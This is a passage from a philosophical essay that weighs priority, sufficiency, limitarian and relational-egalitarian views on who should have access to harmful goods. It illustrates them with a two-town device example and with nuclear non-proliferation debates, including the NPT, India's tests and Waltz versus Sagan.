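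There is also a reason to look at people's prospects. Suppose that Jack and Jill will both die at 40 unless we treat them, and that we can save only one of them, who will then live to 80. Whoever we save, one person lives to 80 and one to 40, so an ex post calculation ranks tossing a coin and simply choosing Jack equally. Parfit thinks we should toss the coin. An ex ante calculation gives the same answer, because the coin gives each of them a life expectancy of 60, and the sum of square roots is larger for two people at 60 (15.5) than for one at 80 and one at 40 (15.3).

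Parfit concludes that both outcomes and prospects matter, but he only partly explains how to weigh them. If several acts have equally good expected outcomes and offer the same total of expected benefits, he favours the one that gives more to people whose prospects are worse. This principle is enough to decide the Jack and Jill case, but not cases where making prospects fairer would make the outcome worse.

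### Equal risks and catastrophes

A government might want both to spread a risk evenly across people and to avoid disasters that kill many at once. *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, shows that these aims conflict. It proves that anyone who prefers equal risks, other things being equal, must be "risk prone" about the number of deaths, meaning that they prefer a gamble between few deaths and many to the certainty of the average number.

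To see why, suppose one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance. Suppose also that their deaths are independent and that we can even out their risks, so that each has a 3 in 8 chance.

| Number of deaths | Probability with unequal risks | Probability with equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24/64 | 25/64 |
| One | 32/64 | 30/64 |
| Two | 8/64 | 9/64 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 either way, but equal risks raise both the chance that both people die and the chance that neither does. The chance that both die is the product of their separate risks, which grows as the risks get closer together if their sum stays fixed. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, prove the result for any number of people, provided that their risks are independent before and after the change.

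That condition rarely holds for things that can cause mass harm, because an epidemic or a large industrial accident tends to kill people together. Bernard and colleagues therefore consider correlated risks. Depending on the correlation, two people who each have a 3 in 8 chance of dying might never die together, or might always do so. For two people, evening out the risks still makes matters more catastrophic if the correlation stays the same or rises. In the example above, where the risks began as independent, it would make a joint death less likely only if the new correlation were below about −0.07. With three or more people, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine whether evening out the risks makes matters more catastrophic.

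In one of their examples, a better car navigation system could reduce the differences between good and bad drivers and so make the risk of an accident more equal. But if every car runs the same software, one fault could crash them all on the same day. A harmful good such as a pathogen can equalize risk in the same way. If a single release would kill everyone in both towns, the risk is equal but as catastrophic as it can be, and people in South gain nothing from North sharing it.

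The priority formula does not capture what is frightening about this. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which everyone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. A lottery might pick exactly one victim. The risks might be independent, with a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Or there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the whole town dies together. If the survivors' lives go equally well in each case, the formula gives all three the same value, whether ex ante or ex post, because we apply it to one person at a time and each person faces the same odds.

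Anyone who thinks the third case is worse therefore needs another reason. Some reasons concern how well off people are. A disaster that kills half a town may leave the survivors without doctors or food, and those losses belong in the calculation. Other reasons, such as the loss of a language or of all the people who would have been born later, need separate principles.

It is unclear how far people share this aversion to catastrophe. An early study, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested whether people regarded the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population as equivalent to everyone running a small independent risk. The results suggested that a majority leaned towards avoiding catastrophe rather than towards equal risks. But Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies from several fields in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* and found more evidence against such an aversion than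 for it. Even a clear result would show only what people prefer, not what they have good reason to prefer.

The formula favors equal risks, but only in its ex ante form. Let being alive be worth 10 and being dead 0. Ex ante, the sum of square roots in the two-person example is 4.97 with unequal risks and 5.00 with equal ones. Ex post, it is 3.95 in both cases. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* draws a similar distinction between the fairness of the process that exposes people to danger and the fairness of the deaths that follow. People in South who have run a greater risk than people in North can complain about the process even if, by luck, nobody has died.

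### Does it matter whose loss it is?

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, agree that we should often help the worse off even when this lowers the total, but they think the priority view gives the wrong explanation. Suppose our choice affects only Tom, who is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. We must commit now either to raising him to 20 if he turns out badly off or to raising him to 91 if he turns out well off. The second option is the better bet for Tom, but an ex post prioritarian has to prefer the first, because a rise from 10 to 20 adds more to the sum of square roots (1.31) than a rise from 80 to 91 (0.60).

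Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this treats Tom's possible futures as if they belonged to different people. When one person loses so that another can gain, the loser has a complaint. But if Tom takes a good bet and loses, we can tell him that it was a good bet for him. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set aside how Tom compares with everyone else, since an egalitarian might want to reduce inequality by helping him if he is badly off.

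Parfit's main reply compares this case with the version that also includes Ted. Tom's prospects are exactly the same in both, and Otsuka agrees that in the two-man version we should help whoever is at 10. Parfit asks why, if Tom can complain in that version, he can't complain when he is alone. Otsuka answers that Ted's presence makes the difference because the two men then have competing claims. Parfit's reply therefore challenges the objection but doesn't refute it, since someone who already accepts Otsuka's answer won't be persuaded by the fact that Tom's own prospects are unchanged.

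Parfit also argues that it is reasonable to be cautious when we choose for someone else. A doctor treating an unconscious patient who may become severely disabled might be right to guard against the worst result, even if the patient could rationally have gambled. If the patient is awake and wants to gamble, Parfit thinks the doctor should normally respect that. *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) adds that priority is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate. Priority may neglect the unity of a single person's life, but that does not straightforwardly count against it as a view about justice between people.

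Parfit's other argument compares two hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but the first seems much worse. Priority for the worse off can explain this, but inequality cannot, because everyone within each hell suffers equally. The debate has since moved on to similar comparisons. O'Brien (2026) discusses one in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, which Otsuka himself found, where the priority view supports the intuitive verdict and egalitarianism at first seems unable to.

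The objection would matter most in cases like the tonic, where the same person takes the risk and stands to lose. A prioritarian official might forbid a gamble that the drinker could reasonably accept. It matters less for North and South, because their interests conflict and Otsuka and Voorhoeve also give priority to the worse off in such conflicts. An ex ante prioritarian can avoid the objection, since Tom's expected level is 50.5 with the better bet and 50 without it. But in the version with two men, the same method implies that we should help whoever is at 80.

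### Is levelling down good after all?

Many people adopt the priority view because it seems to avoid the levelling-down objection. If someone falls from 9 to 4 and nobody gains, the sum of square roots falls by 1, and nothing in the formula counts in favour of the change.

Some critics doubt that the priority view fully escapes the levelling-down objection. On this view, well-being is morally more valuable when it belongs to people who have less of it. If someone at 9 contributes 3 points to the total moral value and someone at 4 contributes 2, each unit of well-being contributes an average of a third of a point at 9 and half a point at 4. Levelling a person down from 9 to 4 therefore makes their remaining well-being more valuable per unit, and a critic may say that this is an improvement in one respect.

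But prioritarians want a larger sum, which shrinks in the example, and they need not think that value per unit is worth having. A shop owner who sells off all but the most expensive stock at a loss raises the average value of what is left, but has no reason to be even slightly pleased. The criticism does succeed against a different view, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off than others. That view faces the objection for the same reason egalitarianism does, because it is about relative positions.

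### An argument against both equality and priority

*Against Equality and Priority* (Huemer 2012) compares three possible worlds. World A contains a million people at welfare level 101. World A+ contains the same million people at 102 and another million at 1, whose lives are just worth living. World B contains the same two million people as A+, all at 50.

Huemer argues that A+ is better than A, because the original million are better off and the others would rather exist than not. He also argues that A is better than B, because A has a higher total and a higher average, and neither has any inequality. If "better than" is transitive, A+ must be better than B. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare, and many egalitarians, would say that B is better than A+.

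| World | Total well-being (millions) | Average well-being | Total of square roots (millions) | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 101 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| A+ | 103 | 51.5 | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

A prioritarian has to reject one of Huemer's steps but, as the table shows, can choose which. Those who go by the total of the square roots must deny that A is better than B. They prefer a world with lower total and average well-being merely because it contains more people. Those who go by the average must deny that A+ is better than A, so they think it can be bad to add people with worthwhile lives even when everyone else gains. Both positions are uncomfortable.

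Huemer expects prioritarians to deny that A is better than B, and replies that they beg the question if their only ground is the priority view itself. He thinks we should trust his premises because they appeal to people of every political persuasion, while equality and priority appeal mostly to the left. But both premises compare populations of different sizes, and Huemer concedes that such comparisons are notoriously puzzling and that an egalitarian might give them little weight. His conclusion is that we should leave a million people at 1 to keep another million at 102 when everyone could be at 50. That is a claim about a fixed population, where our judgments are usually firmer. It is at least as reasonable to keep the judgment that everyone should be at 50 and remain unsure about his premises.

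If Huemer were right, universal denial would still be best for North and South, since it leaves nobody worse off. If universal denial were impossible, South would get the device only if p were above 0.67, the threshold set by simple addition. Someone who rejects Huemer's conclusion need not accept the priority view. They may prefer B because people at 50 have enough and people at 1 do not.

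## Checking whether everyone has enough and whether anyone has too much

On the sufficiency view, South's complaint about the device depends on whether it leaves anyone in South without enough.

### Frankfurt and Crisp on having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that economic equality has no moral importance of its own, and that what matters is for everyone to have enough. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, quotes his explanation that people have enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be. Their lives may still go badly, but they cannot reasonably blame this on having too little money. By this standard, everyone, even someone who has none, has enough of a useless poison.

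Temkin complains that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, because egalitarians already accept that economic inequality as such is not what matters. The philosopher Roger Crisp avoids this complaint by applying the idea of having enough to how well people's lives go. He imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off, but only until their lives are sufficiently good. In his view, helping people below this threshold matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the more they would gain. Unless the benefits are trivial, helping them takes absolute priority over helping people above the threshold. Among people above it, nobody has priority.

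In Crisp's best-known example, we can give fine wine either to 10 rich people, raising their welfare from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks the rich should get no priority for being worse off, even if the two groups are the same size. Temkin suspects that some readers agree because they picture film stars who all have more money than they need, and forget that the rich are supposed to have worse lives than the super-rich.

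Absolute priority is very demanding. If the threshold is 25, Crisp's principle implies that it is better to raise one person from 22 to 24 than to raise any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because only the person at 22 calls for compassion. But the people at 26 are only slightly better off than that person, and it is hard to believe that their much larger gains matter so little.

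### What matters above the threshold

The philosopher Paula Casal divides the sufficiency view into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that further distributive requirements, such as equality and priority, do not apply above that threshold. Axelsen and Nielsen point out in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* that many people who reject the sufficiency view accept some form of the positive thesis. Most of the controversy is about the negative one.

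According to *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Casal argues that Frankfurt never shows that the distribution of additional resources stops mattering once everyone has enough, a claim known as the negative thesis. *Why not More Equality?* explains that this thesis puzzles people who start from a presumption of equality because it tolerates inequalities even when nothing special, such as people's choices or efforts, justifies them. For example, if a town where everyone has enough receives a windfall, the negative thesis gives no reason to object to the mayor's friends getting all of it. In *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Farrelly (2007) reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

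Shields replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which holds that our reasons for helping people change once they have enough, but do not disappear. Hunger, for instance, is a strong reason to give someone food. Once they have eaten, we may still have a different, weaker reason to give them a better dinner tomorrow. Timmer (2021) notes that defenders and critics of the sufficiency view define it as the positive thesis combined with either the negative or the shift thesis.

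### Enough security

Nobody needs a worthless good to have enough, so refusing someone access does not by itself push them below any threshold. If they fall below one, it is because of what other people do or might do with the good. The relevant threshold is therefore one of security against such uses.

Axelsen and Nielsen's definition of having enough suits this threshold. They say that people have enough when they are free from duress, meaning significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of life. A southerner who no longer dares to travel to work because of North's device is under duress, even if nobody has ever used the device on her. Wanting a second device and being unable to get one does not put a northerner under duress.

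Suppose people in the two towns are secure enough if their well-being is at least 5. North's well-being never falls below 8, so only South's level matters.

| Arrangement | South's level | Enough if the threshold is 5? | Enough if the threshold is 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal denial (both cases) | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Case 1, one-sided access | 5 | Yes | No |
| Case 1, universal access | 4 | No | No |
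| Case 2, one-sided access | 3 | No | No |
| Case 2, universal access | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |

With the threshold at 5, South has enough in Case 1 when only North has the device, but not when both towns do. In Case 2 the reverse is true.

Case 1 also shows a weakness of the negative thesis. When North gets the device, South falls from 6 to 5 and nobody gains. But everyone still has enough, so on the negative thesis the people of South have no complaint about distribution. A defender could correctly reply that it is wrong to injure people however well off they are, but that reason has nothing to do with sufficiency. Crisp suggests that above the threshold it may be best to maximise total well-being, which would count against the device because the total falls from 16 to 15. On Shields's view, South's loss matters too, though less than a loss below 5 would. Both views rely on something besides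 the importance of having enough, which supports Casal's conclusion.

### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is 5.2 instead of 5, South no longer has enough under one-sided access in Case 1, although nobody's life has changed. Shields lists Richard Arneson, Casal, Robert Goodin, Brad Hooker and John Rawls among the critics who object that such thresholds are arbitrary or vague.

The choice of threshold can make a large practical difference. Suppose again that nobody can take North's device away, we have to decide whether South should have one too, and p is the probability of Case 2. If we care only about how many people have enough, and the threshold is 5, South has enough with probability p if it has the device and 1 − p if it doesn't, so it should have the device if p is above 0.5. If the threshold is 5.2, South never has enough without the device, so even a tiny chance of Case 2 is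 sufficient reason to provide it.

This sensitivity depends on how we use the threshold. We could add up how far people fall below it instead of counting how many do. With the threshold at 5, South's expected shortfall is 2p without the device and 1 − p with it, so South should have the device if p is above a third. Or we could follow the shift thesis and make each unit of well-being below the threshold count, say, three times as much as a unit above it. Shields does not propose this formula, but it is a simple way to represent a shift.

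| How we use the threshold | South should have the device if p is above (threshold 5) | South should have the device if p is above (threshold 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the people who have enough | 0.50 | 0 |
| Add up the shortfalls | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Triple the weight of well-being below the threshold | 0.48 | 0.46 |

So the objection is strongest against the headcount version of the sufficiency view, whose advocates, according to Shields, include Frankfurt and Dale Dorsey. That version also has a problem with what Dorsey calls upward transfers. Suppose a city can move a store of poison from one street to another, which would raise a resident of the first street from 4.9 to 5 and lower a resident of the second from 3 to 1. On the headcount version, this is an improvement, because one more person has enough.

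Defenders of thresholds have two main replies to the charge of arbitrariness. One is that vagueness is not a problem, which Shields attributes to Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* The other is that the priority view has the same difficulty. This reply is fair, since replacing the square root with the logarithm lowered the priority view's bar for giving South the device from 0.56 to 0.47, while moving the threshold from 5 to 5.2 changes the bar by only about 0.02 if we add up the shortfalls or use the triple weight.

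In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall argues that no fundamental value can explain why reaching some particular level makes an outcome better. If he is right, locating the threshold more precisely won't answer the objection. But his argument concerns telic versions of the sufficiency view, which are about what makes outcomes good. Someone could instead hold that the threshold marks how much protection people owe one another.

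Thresholds of security may also be less arbitrary than thresholds of wealth. If parents stop sending their children to school because of the device, or traders stop going to market, people have lost something more definite than a fraction of a unit. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a town where half the traders stay at home.

### When protection uses up everything

No city can prevent every poisoning. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) argues that harms that can't be fully prevented are a serious problem for anyone who gives small benefits above the sufficiency threshold no weight against relieving suffering below it. Rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the threshold, so society would have to spend all its discretionary money on harder and harder cases, leaving nobody able to consume anything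 above the sufficiency level.

Suppose the first million pounds a city spends on searches, guards and antidotes prevents 64 poisonings a year, and each further million prevents half as many as the one before. The tenth million then prevents one poisoning every eight years. If people below the threshold have absolute priority, the city should still spend the tenth million, and the eleventh, even if it has to close its libraries to pay for them.

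The objection is weak against a ban on a worthless good, since nobody loses anything by giving up the good. It applies to the cost of enforcing the ban and of other protection against people who ignore it. The shift thesis is less vulnerable to the objection than absolute priority is, because it allows the city to stop spending on protection once the libraries are worth more, even after giving the victims' losses extra weight.

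Another answer is to define enough security as a sufficiently low risk. If residents have enough when their chance of being poisoned is below one in a million a year, the city can stop once it reaches that threshold. But a few people who had enough security by this definition will still die of poisoning, and the city will have to justify the threshold to their families.

### Capping what people may have

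Frankfurt was clear that having enough means meeting a standard, not staying within a limit. The political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term "limitarianism" for the view that nobody should have more resources than they need to flourish fully. She argues mainly that money above this level adds nothing to its owner's flourishing but could meet other people's urgent needs, and that very rich people can turn money into political influence. Timmer has defended limitarianism as a presumption, on which we should treat a distribution as unjust if anyone exceeds the limit, unless there is a good reason not to.

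*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in sufficiency should also accept limits. It considers the objection that, according to the negative thesis, no distributive requirements apply once everyone has enough. For a harmful good, this objection fails whenever exceeding the limit leaves someone else without enough, because the positive thesis, that everyone should have enough, then supports the limit. The objection is stronger in Case 1 with the threshold at 5, since North can have the device while South still has enough.

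If nobody needs any of a good to flourish, the natural limit is zero. This limit suits a worthless good better than a rule of equal shares, which would allow everyone to have one harmful device as well as nobody having any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard objection to giving everyone identical bundles of goods: other allocations would make some people better off and nobody worse off. For example, people who prefer apples could swap with people who prefer oranges. When everybody has a harmful device that benefits no one, they can all give up their devices and be better off without any swaps.

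A cap also keeps applying, whereas some egalitarian principles require equality only at the start and then let people use what they have as they like. If everyone starts without a device and somebody later builds one, that person has broken a cap of zero but not a principle of equal starts.

Outside such clear cases, a cap of zero may be too strict. The smallpox virus is useful for some research, so it makes sense to let a few laboratories hold it. WHO also lets other laboratories hold a limited amount of the virus's genome. Timmer's presumption suits goods like this because it requires the people who want them to justify having them. A laboratory that wanted live virus would have to show that its research required it, and would lose access if the research no longer did.

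A cap of zero is also a poor guide when people are going to break it. If North keeps its device, one town is already over the limit, and giving South a device would put a second town over. Someone who only counts violations would therefore keep the device from South even in Case 2, where this leaves South at 3 instead of 5.5. Anyone who defends the cap because it protects people should be willing to give it up when it stops protecting them.

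### Who enforces the cap?

Someone has to enforce a cap of zero, and the enforcer may need the thing that everyone else has to give up. Suppose an agency in North collects all the devices but keeps one to use against anyone who builds another. The agency exceeds the cap, so the rule has produced one-sided access. Even if the agency never used its device, people might object to being in its power.

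How much the risk of misuse matters depends on how South would fare under universal access. Let q be the probability that the agency misuses its device and leaves South as badly off as under one-sided access. In Case 1, South's expected level with the agency is 6 − q, which is better than the 4 it gets under universal access even if misuse is certain. In Case 2, its expected level with the agency is 6 − 3q, compared with 5.5 under universal access, so South does better with the agency only if q is below one sixth. If we care only about South's chance of having at least 5, universal access is better in Case 2 whenever q is above zero, because it guarantees that South has enough.

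An enforcer does not always have to hold the good. Police can confiscate poison without using any themselves, and they can destroy it instead of storing it. WHO inspects the laboratories that hold the smallpox virus but has no stock of its own. But it cannot seize the virus from a government that refuses to give it up. If North's device could defeat any ordinary police force, an agency without such a device could inspect North's stores and report what it found, but could not make North disarm.

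## Checking whether access gives some people power over others

Suppose North alone has the device, has never used it and treats South kindly. North is still at 10 and South at 6, as under universal denial. The gap between them has not grown, nobody who was badly off has lost anything, and South still has enough, so the last three checks give no new grounds for objection. But South's council now asks for North's approval before building a mill or changing a toll, because North could wreck the town if offended. Relational egalitarians think this is already unjust.

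### Power that nobody uses

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarian movements have historically opposed hierarchies of people more than unequal amounts of goods. On a distributive theory, two people are equal if they have the same amount of something, such as income. On Anderson's relational theory, they are equal if each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. Equals, she writes, "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". By this standard, the people of South are not North's equals, even if North treats them politely.

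Anderson's theory also suggests a better way for South to put its complaint. She criticises theories that test fairness by envy, as Ronald Dworkin's island auction does, because "I want what you have" gives the other person no reason to hand anything over. South's complaint that "they have it and we do not" sounds a lot like envy. South could instead say "they can do this to us, and we have no say in it", which does not imply that South wants a device of its own.

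She also thinks a remedy should match the injustice it is meant to correct. If North paid every southerner yearly for putting up with the device, they would be richer, but North would still have power over them.

Anderson demands equality in only some things. Society must give every citizen the same number of votes, but it need not offer free card lessons, because being bad at cards does not oppress anyone. The device is more like a vote than like skill at cards, because it affects whose wishes prevail. Unlike with votes, though, people can be equals when nobody has a device.

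The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a position like North's domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases and the other cannot control or check it. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill. The master need not benefit from the arrangement either. A northerner who inherited the device, found it a nuisance and put it in storage would still have this power over South.

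Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks this definition is too broad. Any three of your neighbours could probably overpower you together, so if the ability to interfere were enough, nearly everyone would be dominated. He thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, which means standing below another person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard when nothing about the relationship tempers it. It helps, for instance, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the stronger one has power only through an office and has to answer for how they use it. Your neighbours do not usually stand above you in this way, but whoever controls North's device does stand above the people of South.

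These accounts can disagree about universal access. If each town can destroy the other, neither ranks above the other, so the complaint about inferiority disappears, although everyone may be terrified. On Pettit's account, whether North still dominates South depends on whether South's device stops North from interfering as it pleases. It mostly does in Case 2, where deterrence works. In Case 1, some people misuse the device whatever the other town might do in return, so if both towns have it, each contains people who can injure the other at will.

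Kolodny's complaint is also one that individuals have against other individuals, and giving a device to a town does not give it to every resident. If South's mayor keeps the town's device in a vault, the two mayors may now be equals, but an ordinary southerner still ranks below North's mayor and now also faces a more powerful mayor at home.

A sceptic could say that we object to the kindly master only because we can't quite believe in his kindness. Real masters die, quarrel or go bankrupt, so a slave always runs some risk, and that risk, rather than domination, might explain our reaction. This is a good reason to distrust the purest version of the example. But risk doesn't explain everything. Even if an insurer covered all of South's losses from the device, the council would still be asking North's permission to build a mill.

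It also matters whether living under someone's power is itself bad for people. If it is, South has fallen below 6 and the device is harmful even while it sits in the shed, so the loss matters on the priority view. If it isn't, an unused device is objectionable only on a view that gives weight to relations between people as well as to how well their lives go.

### Reasons that are neither telic nor deontic

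North's power over South does not fit easily into Parfit's two kinds of egalitarianism. Telic egalitarians compare levels of well-being, which may not have changed. Deontic egalitarians look for wrongdoing, and there may have been none, since North could have dug up the device by accident.

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the most plausible egalitarian views are neither telic nor deontic. Drawing on Scanlon, Rawls, Nagel and Parfit, he lists five ways in which inequality can be bad: it can stigmatise people as inferior, put some in the power of others, weaken self-respect, encourage servility, and damage friendly relations across a society. (A sixth reason, that reducing inequality often relieves suffering, is humanitarian, and someone who doesn't care about equality could accept it.) He calls a view based on these five reasons non-intrinsic egalitarianism.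 On this view, inequality is bad, as telic egalitarians say, but because of what it does to the way people live together.

The view has different implications from both of its rivals. In Parfit's divided world, where nobody has crossed the Atlantic, none of the five reasons applies, so O'Neill thinks egalitarians have nothing to object to. Once the two halves are in contact, the reasons can apply, even if nobody is to blame for the inequality and the halves share no government. O'Neill adds that an inequality matters more when the people concerned are in closer contact. Weapons can create that contact, since two countries that never trade or visit are still in a relationship if one has missiles that can reach the other.

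O'Neill is less troubled by levelling down than Parfit is. He compares a society where half the people are at 150 and half at 100 with one where everyone is at 99. If the first is full of servility and exploitation, he thinks the second is better in one way, and that someone could reasonably prefer it overall. But he rejects levelling down in what he calls the starkest case, where everyone is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other. People are now equally well off, but relations between them are worse than before. O'Neill thinks nothing has been gained, whereas a telic egalitarian has to say that the equality itself is a gain.

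Giving South a device could leave both towns victims of domination. If they used their devices to extort money from each other in alternate years, each would be dominated despite their equal access and perhaps equal well-being. O'Neill relies on what he calls a "deep social fact", that reducing inequality almost always improves relations between people. This is plausible for income but much less so for access to weapons, where equality can come from arming everybody.

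### When taking something away helps those without it

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods as goods whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on those people's place in the distribution. A qualification, for example, may be worth less in the job market once other applicants have better ones. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, lists legal representation and political influence among Brighouse and Swift's other examples. The value of your lawyer in court depends partly on how good the other side's lawyer is.

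If Brighouse and Swift are right, taking the expensive lawyer away from one side may leave the other side better off in absolute terms, not just relative to its opponent. People who care about priority or sufficiency then have a reason to level down positional goods too. But in an abstract that Brighouse (2004) posted in *More on Positional Goods*, they acknowledge that some goods have both positional and non-positional value, and that an unequal distribution may leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. For example, someone who loses a job to a better-educated rival may still benefit as a patient from other people's ten years of medical study.

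Tyssedal thinks the argument for levelling down fails even in its central case. If ten people compete for three attractive jobs, and the jobs go to the three with the most education, then narrowing the differences in education without changing the ranking doesn't change who gets them. If everyone has the same education, employers need some other way to choose, but there are still only three jobs. The people at the bottom gain at most a chance of doing better under the new method. The objection is persuasive for jobs, but it holds only if the supply of what people are competing for is fixed or nearly fixed.

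Both towns can be safe from attack at once, as they are under universal denial, so safety is not in fixed supply. When only North has the stealing device, North is at 12 and South is at 3. Destroying the device returns them to 10 and 6. North loses 2 and South gains 3, so disarmament levels North down but benefits South. Destroying the original device levels down only North's access and power.

Tyssedal's objection still applies to some weapons. If the towns are fighting over one river and North would win with clubs anyway, destroying the device will not get South any water, though the fighting may do less damage. The point about rankings applies too. If North cuts its stock from a hundred devices to fifty and one is enough to destroy South, the people of South are still at its mercy. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from an estimated 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This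 has probably made everyone safer, but it has done little to change which countries could destroy others.

### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) puts one-sided access to nuclear weapons into law. It defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members keep their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, agree under Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

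Ethics & International Affairs (2013) describes the NPT as the only treaty that codifies a stark inequity between states with a weapon and states without it. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, forbid those weapons to all their members. In the same journal, Nina Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that much of the developing world sees the nuclear regime's problems as overwhelmingly about whether its norms, rules and procedures are just and fair. Her account usefully corrects the habit of blaming the treaty's troubles on a few rule-breakers.

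On Broome's account of fairness, the non-nuclear states have a claim to progress on disarmament because the five nuclear-weapon states promised it and the non-nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain. They have this claim even though nobody owed them nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, described non-proliferation and disarmament as two sides of the same coin. If the five regard their own status as permanent, they are accepting the other states' restraint without keeping their own promise.

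The inspections are also unequal. The treaty requires IAEA safeguards in the states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept them on civilian sites they choose themselves. So the countries most able to destroy others are the ones not required to accept inspections. The practical reason is that inspectors are looking for new bombs, and the five are already known to have some. But if the rules were designed to protect weak states from strong ones, they would have made inspecting the strong states the first priority.

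### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India never joined the treaty. It fought a border war with China in 1962. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and India tested a device of its own in 1974. In May 1998 India carried out five more tests, which Jaswant Singh defended in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh was then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, so his article is an argument by one of the parties.

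Singh argues mainly that the case against Indian nuclear weapons is inconsistent. He asks why weapons that make the five recognised nuclear states more secure would be dangerous in Indian hands, and why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He objects in particular to the 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely, which he thinks made nuclear weapons legitimate for those five countries for ever. He also points out that the American arsenal protects many states that have no nuclear weapons of their own, including Japan and South Korea. On his account, only Africa and southern Asia were left without nuclear protection. India demanded either universal disarmament or "equal security for the entire world".

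This is a stronger complaint than envy. Singh insists that India would be safer in a world without bombs, and he does not say that a bomb is worth having for its own sake. India was an original party to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which suggests that it could accept a weapons ban that applied to everyone.

Critics at home disputed the facts. An article in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that India was more secure before the tests than ten years earlier, because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. It added that the tests contradicted India's own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Another weakness in Singh's argument is that equal security for the entire world would have to include Pakistan, which carried out its own tests about two weeks after India's. If China's bomb gave India a reason to want one, India's bomb gave Pakistan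 the same reason, and neither country's tests made Nepal or Bangladesh more secure.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear spread

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the answer to Singh's question was simply that deterrence works for everyone. In 1981 he argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would be better than either no spread or rapid spread. In his view, leaders go to war when they think they might win without losing too much, and a nuclear war would be so obviously terrible that even reckless leaders become careful. A country doesn't need to match its enemy's arsenal to deter an attack. It needs only a few weapons that could survive a first strike, because no gain is worth losing several cities. Nuclear weapons therefore let weak states resist strong ones in a way that tanks do not. This gives Waltz's argument some appeal for people worried about domination, although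 he was mainly interested in peace.

Scott Sagan replied in the 1990s that Waltz had described what sensible governments would do, but that military organisations look after the weapons. Deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival whose arsenal is not yet ready, each side builds forces that can survive an attack, and nobody uses a weapon by accident or without permission. Sagan argued that militaries tend to fail at all three unless civilians control them firmly. Officers are inclined to favour preventive war, as some American officers did in the early Cold War. Officers also follow routines that can leave weapons exposed, and they hide their mistakes.

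In 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan fought in the mountains near Kargil, killing around a thousand people or more. Sagan's side took this as proof that nuclear weapons do not prevent war between the countries that have them. Waltz's side could answer that neither country let the fighting grow into a full-scale war.

The world Waltz describes resembles Case 2 and the one Sagan describes resembles Case 1, so their dispute is largely about the probability p in the break-even calculation. The historical record does not settle it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that could be luck if the yearly risk is small, and one failure could do more damage than decades of deterrence prevented. Sagan's argument seems the safer guide for policy because it requires less confidence in how every future nuclear government will behave.

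### The ban treaty and the 2026 conference

Most of the world's governments prefer the other half of Singh's demand, universal disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. It forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host anyone else's, and makes no exception for the five. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its arsenal or by agreeing to a timetable for destroying it.

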